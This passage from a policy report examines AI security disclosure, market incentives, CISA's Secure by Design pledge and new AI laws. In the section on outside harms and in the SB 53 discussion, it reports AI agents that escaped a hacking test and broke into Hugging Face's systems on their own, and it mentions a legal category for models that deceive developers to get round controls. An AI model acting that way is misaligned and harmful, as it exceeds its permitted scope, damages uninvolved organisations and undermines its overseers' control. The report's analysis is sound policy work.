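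Agents whose makers disclose a lot can still have weaknesses. Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information only for Claude Code, yet it was among the eight agents with reported incidents or security concerns. So was Manus, for which they found one kind. More researchers look for flaws in popular products, so incident counts cannot show which of the two is safer. Perplexity had documented no safety tests specific to Comet, its web-browsing agent, and outside researchers found several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025.

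A company's silence about its security tests is stronger evidence of weak security when more secure companies publish their results. Suppose half of all agent makers have good security, and 40 per cent of those publish test results, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100 makers, 75 publish nothing, and 45 of these have weak security. Knowing that a maker is silent therefore raises the chance that its security is weak only from 50 to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of the secure makers published and the rate among the others stayed the same, only 50 makers would be silent. Of these, 45 would have weak security, so the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

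The market today looks more like the first case, since 25 of 30 agents have no published internal safety results. When a maker publishes no results, a customer should treat its security as unknown and ask for evidence. If publication became normal, refusing to publish would count heavily against a company.

Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the index's 100 indicators was proprietary. That is a plausible reason not to describe training methods, but it would be a poor reason to withhold a policy for reporting flaws, which takes almost no effort to publish and reveals little.

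For some principles, publishing is itself the safeguard. Researchers cannot report a flaw to an unpublished address, and customers cannot respond to an advisory that the maker keeps to itself. Staufer and colleagues found a bug bounty or reporting programme for only 18 of 30 agents. Whatever their internal security was like, the makers of the other 12 fell short in practice because they gave outside researchers no published way to report flaws. Makers also fall short when they leave out component lists or publish test scores without the test conditions, because customers then cannot work out their own risk.

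### Principles against measured practice

Researchers can best measure practices that leave public documents or files to count. They have the weakest data on the safeguards that decide whether an attack succeeds, because measuring those requires testing products as delivered or inspecting the companies that make them. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed agents as a follow-up to their survey. In the table, "no good measurement" means no study described so far supports even a rough estimate of how common the practice is.

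| Principle | What researchers have measured | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility for customers' security | Nothing comparable across AI companies | No good measurement |
| Model threats before building | Practitioners' opinions of three methods | No good measurement |
| Publish model files that cannot run code | Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular new repositories | Good for Hugging Face |
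| Check where a model came from | Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of checks, and cite work that found model dependencies poorly tracked | Partial: mostly open-source projects |
| Screen training data for poison | Nothing beyond what developers say about their data | No good measurement |
| Protect weights from theft | 8 of 13 developers describe their measures, according to Wan and colleagues | No good measurement of whether the measures work |
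| Limit what an agent can do | 68% of agents take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, according to Pan and colleagues | Partial: self-reported, from a selective sample |
| Deliver products with safe settings | Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 agents | No good measurement of the settings themselves |
| Accept reports of flaws | 18 of 30 agents have a bounty or reporting programme | Good for whether a programme exists |
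| Fix flaws quickly and completely | Individual cases, such as EchoLeak | No good measurement |
| List models and datasets | Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for 39% of 97,940 public models | Good for presence, none for accuracy |
| Describe the training data | Developers earned 15% of the points for data properties | Good for 13 developers in 2025 |
| Report tests with their conditions | None of 13 developers adequately disclosed overlap, and 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results | Good for public reports |
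| Allow independent checks | Outside testing documented for 3 of 30 agents | Partial: misses confidential tests |

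## Commercial incentives and legal duties

Lack of skill explains only some of these gaps. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ many security specialists, yet none earned half the points in the 2025 transparency index. Companies also have commercial reasons to spend too little on security and to disclose little about it, and several new laws are meant to change that.

### Why good security often doesn't pay

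**Buyers can't tell which AI systems are secure.** In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a shop would pay £10,000 a year for a refund assistant that resists attack and £6,000 for one that doesn't, and half of those on sale are secure. If the shop can't tell them apart, it will offer the average, £8,000. A secure assistant costs its maker £9,000 a year to provide and an insecure one £5,000, so the makers of secure assistants lose money and leave. Once the shop realises that only insecure assistants remain, it offers £6,000. Nobody then sells a secure assistant, even though the shop would have paid £1,000 more than it costs to provide.

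The transparency index gives this argument some support. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on a model's risks and can use technical details, so developers gain more by disclosing those details. However, the business group is small, one of its members, Amazon, scored only 39, and the scores measure disclosure rather than security.

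Buyers do pay for security features that appear on a price list. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, Jason Kikta, security chief at the software company Automox, complains that many suppliers turn multi-factor authentication and logs into "profit centers". Akerlof's argument therefore applies best to qualities that cannot be listed this way, such as the quality of the code or a model's resistance to hostile emails.

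Developers have less incentive to add safeguards when much of the harm would fall on others. Suppose a safeguard costs £20,000 and would prevent £100,000 of expected harm, of which only £10,000 would fall on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will leave the safeguard out. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe the July 2026 breach as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own. Hugging Face had to detect and stop an attack that began in another company's test. OpenAI was also harmed, through bad publicity and the loss of a research model. McKinney and Python mention other victims, including the Australian healthcare system's website, and write that developers noticed most of the incidents long afterwards. These cases show that outsiders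 can bear the harm, but not how large their share usually is.

**Customers reward speed**, though the evidence for this is weaker. Zabierek and Lord (2026) write in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the industry's incentives favour speed to market over customers' safety, but they are campaigners and give no measurements. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to ship bug fixes faster, days before attackers exploited the change. That is one case, and there seems to be no study of whether makers lose sales when they delay a release for security.

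**Disclosure can bring lawsuits and help rivals.** Far more developers in the index published capability tests than risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help sell a model, while a report of its risks could help an injured customer sue. All 13 developers publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court. Developers that list their training data sources may also be supplying evidence for copyright lawsuits like the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. As for rivals, Wan and colleagues found that smaller developers were more willing than the largest ones to explain how they build their models.

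These pressures still leave companies a good deal of choice. IBM and Writer both published what they spent building their models. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Anthropic and Google withhold some information for security reasons, but both describe how they protect their weights. This suggests that companies can often disclose useful information about sensitive subjects without much danger.

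### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA first tried to change these incentives by persuasion. On 8 May 2024, 68 software companies signed its Secure by Design Pledge. Each promised to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- reduce default passwords
- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability
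- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy that lets researchers test products and report vulnerabilities
- issue complete and timely CVE records
- give customers logs or other evidence of intrusions

The pledge covers business software, and none of its seven goals is specific to AI. An AI company could meet them all without screening its training data or limiting what its agents can do. Signatories choose how to demonstrate progress, and CISA only encourages those that make no progress to explain why. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted them.

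Six months into CISA's secure-by-design pledge, 248 companies had signed it. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 had published concrete reports and that the results exceeded expectations. He said CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, because customers should be able to see who had kept their promises. CISA planned to publish its own progress reports and to find a civil-society group to give an independent view, since it did not want to both run the programme and judge it.

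Some signatories made useful changes. Fortinet began requiring automatic security updates, and Snowflake announced that it would block logins that rely on a password alone. Microsoft committed to filing CVEs for all vulnerabilities in its cloud products, which goes beyond the pledge and covers flaws such as EchoLeak that customers don't have to patch. It is hard to say how much of this the pledge caused. Sophos told The Record that it had met the core requirements of all seven goals, but it had made multi-factor authentication compulsory before it signed.

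CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten of the more than 250 companies that eventually signed the pledge. The list is incomplete, since it omits Sophos. It contains no independent assessment, and CISA neither checks nor enforces compliance. The public therefore knows what a few companies chose to report, but not how many signatories kept the pledge.

The programme then lost its leaders. Cable left in January 2025. *CISA loses secure by design leaders among voluntary departures* (Livesay, 2025) reported that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who ran the programme, announced their departures on 21 April. In March, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", but did not name the programme. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".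 CISA has kept publishing guidance since then, including the 2026 documents on vulnerability reports, component lists and agents.

According to MeriTalk, Lord and Zabierek moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. On 9 November 2026 they launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. They want it to measure the state of software security, change market forces and policy incentives, and raise what the public expects of software makers. This goes further than the pledge, which relied on companies' goodwill. In one of their first pieces of work, they told NIST that the main problem with the National Vulnerability Database is that nobody is accountable for the quality of a record when it is created, and proposed giving software makers that responsibility. The Software Safety Institute is asking for donations and has no legal powers, so its influence will depend on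 whether its measurements embarrass companies or persuade legislators.

CISA compared its campaign to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which exposed dangerous car designs. Congress passed a binding vehicle-safety law the following year, so the comparison supports regulation more than it supports a pledge.

### What buyers can demand

Customers can also use their spending to reward security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the 2023 guidance want buyers to question suppliers closely, write secure-by-design practices into their purchasing rules and press suppliers to publish their own practices. They call this "secure by demand". The Center for Internet Security's *CIS and SAFECode Release Secure by Design v1.1* (2026) announces a guide to assessing suppliers that has more on AI than the previous version.

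If the shop buys its refund assistant, it could ask which attacks the supplier tested, whether logs cost extra, and how much notice it will get before the model changes. It may not be able to check the answers, so it should also ask for a guarantee, one of the remedies Akerlof discussed. Suppose the supplier agrees to repay any refund the assistant issues because of a hidden instruction. In the earlier example, one bad night could cost the supplier £40,000 if its assistant had no daily limit, but at most £6,000 if it had one. A supplier with a safer assistant can offer the guarantee at lower cost, so the offer is some evidence that the product is safe.

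Large buyers have more influence than a small shop, which usually has to accept standard terms. Even so, some of the US officials whom Hamer and colleagues heard from could not get complete component lists. The pledge did not help them much either, because CISA warns that a listed company has not necessarily met the minimum security standards of any federal contract. Procurement also does little for people who never bought the product. A recruitment firm may negotiate hard over its own losses and ignore the job applicants whose data it holds.

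### What the laws require

Binding rules can protect those people and apply to companies that would never sign a pledge. The table lists the rules' main requirements as of December 2026.

| Law | What companies must secure | What they must disclose, and to whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The most capable models and the infrastructure they run on | Public: a summary of training data. Deployers and regulators: technical documentation. EU AI Office: serious incidents with the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 |
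| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | The whole system, including against data poisoning and hostile inputs | Deployers: instructions and known limits. Regulators: technical documentation | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and installable software, including default settings and updates | Authorities: exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Users: fixed vulnerabilities | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
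| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises, which must cover unreleased weights | Public: the framework and a report on each new model. State: serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Public: as in California. State: ownership details, and serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
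| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Seven of the 13 developers in the transparency index signed all of it, and xAI signed part. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but cannot require it, so much of the new information goes to regulators rather than the public. The main exception is the training-data summary, which the Act requires developers to publish. Wan and colleagues expect the summary to raise future index scores on the subject developers now disclose least about.

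The product that screens job applications counts as high-risk, while the refund assistant probably doesn't. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for the screening product's maker to comply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into certain regulated products is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

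The EU Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to secure by design because it makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's security throughout a support period and requires secure default settings. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains what the first deadline means for open-source projects. Since that deadline, manufacturers must report incidents that put malicious code into their products. The October attack on LiteLLM came six weeks later, so a company that sold such a library commercially in the EU would probably have had to warn the authorities within a day. However, the Act mostly excludes software that customers use only as an online service, which is how many companies sell AI.

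The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They also may not make materially false statements about their compliance, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. The law sets no minimum standard for protecting model weights, and developers can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

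Its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of the four categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, which the Hugging Face breach did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that escaped a hacking test qualify. Covino and colleagues think the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, concluded in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell the public or a government about the breach.

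According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed the definition of an incident by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. They also made risk assessments of internally used models confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act resembles California's law but adds a state office that can make rules, and large developers will share the office's costs. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York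 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and California has the same exemption. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it leaves the public dependent on what they volunteer. IRMI notes that the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

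Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If the auditors get good access, these audits could help with a weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company can withdraw the invitation.

**Penalties.** A developer with worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or $300 million, under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and up to 2.5 per cent, or $250 million, under the Cyber Resilience Act. California's maximum of $1 million per violation, confirmed by Latham & Watkins, is less than the company's revenue for one hour. In New York the limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state penalties are too small to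 deter such a company by themselves, though the publicity of a prosecution might.

The state laws may also face a federal challenge. Mondaq describes an executive order of December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws it considers inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, though Congress has not passed one. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three pending federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. This would give a company in OpenAI's position a direct financial reason to protect a company in Hugging Face's position.

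### Which gaps the laws would close

| Measured gap | What the laws add | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers earned 15% of the points for data properties | A public summary in the EU | A summary need not name every source, so it may not settle whether a poisoned forum was included |
| 4 of 13 developers published risk tests on release | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in California and New York | Test conditions, and everyday risks such as prompt injection |
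| 8 of 13 describe how they protect weights | A published account from every large frontier developer | Any minimum level of protection |
| 12 of 30 agents have no reporting programme | A compulsory disclosure policy under the Cyber Resilience Act | Agents sold only as online services |
| Incomplete lists of components | A software list under the same Act | The list need cover only top-level components, and the maker need not publish it |
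| 25 of 30 agents have no published internal safety results | Very little | Most companies that build agents on somebody else's model |
| Outside testing documented for 3 of 30 agents | Audits of large developers in Illinois | Agents from everyone else |

The state laws focus on the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. That priority is defensible, but it means the laws do almost nothing about the refund assistant. A small company that sells one has not trained a frontier model, and its mistakes will not injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

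Legal duties seem to change behaviour, although the evidence is indirect. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index. In 2023, only 20 offered outsiders a dedicated way to report vulnerabilities. By January 2025, as new EU rules approached, 37 did. The study does not show that the rules caused the rise. It also covers only some of Germany's largest companies, and smaller ones may have moved more slowly.

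### Objections to regulation

The cost of compliance falls hardest on small firms. If the paperwork for a product costs £20,000, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £500,000 and a negligible share of Microsoft's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept that secure by design may raise development costs and that smaller makers may struggle with it. They expect lower maintenance and patching costs to compensate in the long run, but give no figures. *CYBERFORT* (2026) presents a tool to help small firms comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. Its completed case study gives some idea of the work involved: a security-monitoring product had at least one control for 27 of the 42 applicable objectives and none for the other 15.

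US states avoid this problem by exempting small firms from the main duties, but this creates the gaps described above. It would be better to reduce small firms' paperwork and keep the basic safeguards. A small firm's default password is as easy to guess as a large firm's, and removing it costs very little.

Compliance can also produce documents without improving security. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) studied industrial equipment with basic design flaws and found that 74 per cent of the products held security certificates. The researchers blame vague definitions, evaluations that cover only part of a product, and tests that check whether a security feature works but not whether an attacker can bypass it. The study did not compare these products with secure ones, so the figure doesn't show whether certified products are more or less likely to be secure.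 A similar criticism applies to SB 53, which holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring results that a tester can check.

Other critics think it is too early to set standards for a technology that changes every few months. The EU's experience gives them some support. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. A 2024 law requiring prompt-injection filters would have committed companies to a defence that adaptive attackers now defeat. That risk is a reason to keep particular techniques out of statutes and leave them to bodies that can revise their rules, as New York's new office can. But it hardly justifies postponing duties that don't depend on unsettled science, such as publishing an address for reporting flaws, including logs in the basic price, or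 telling an affected company within days that an AI agent has broken into its systems.
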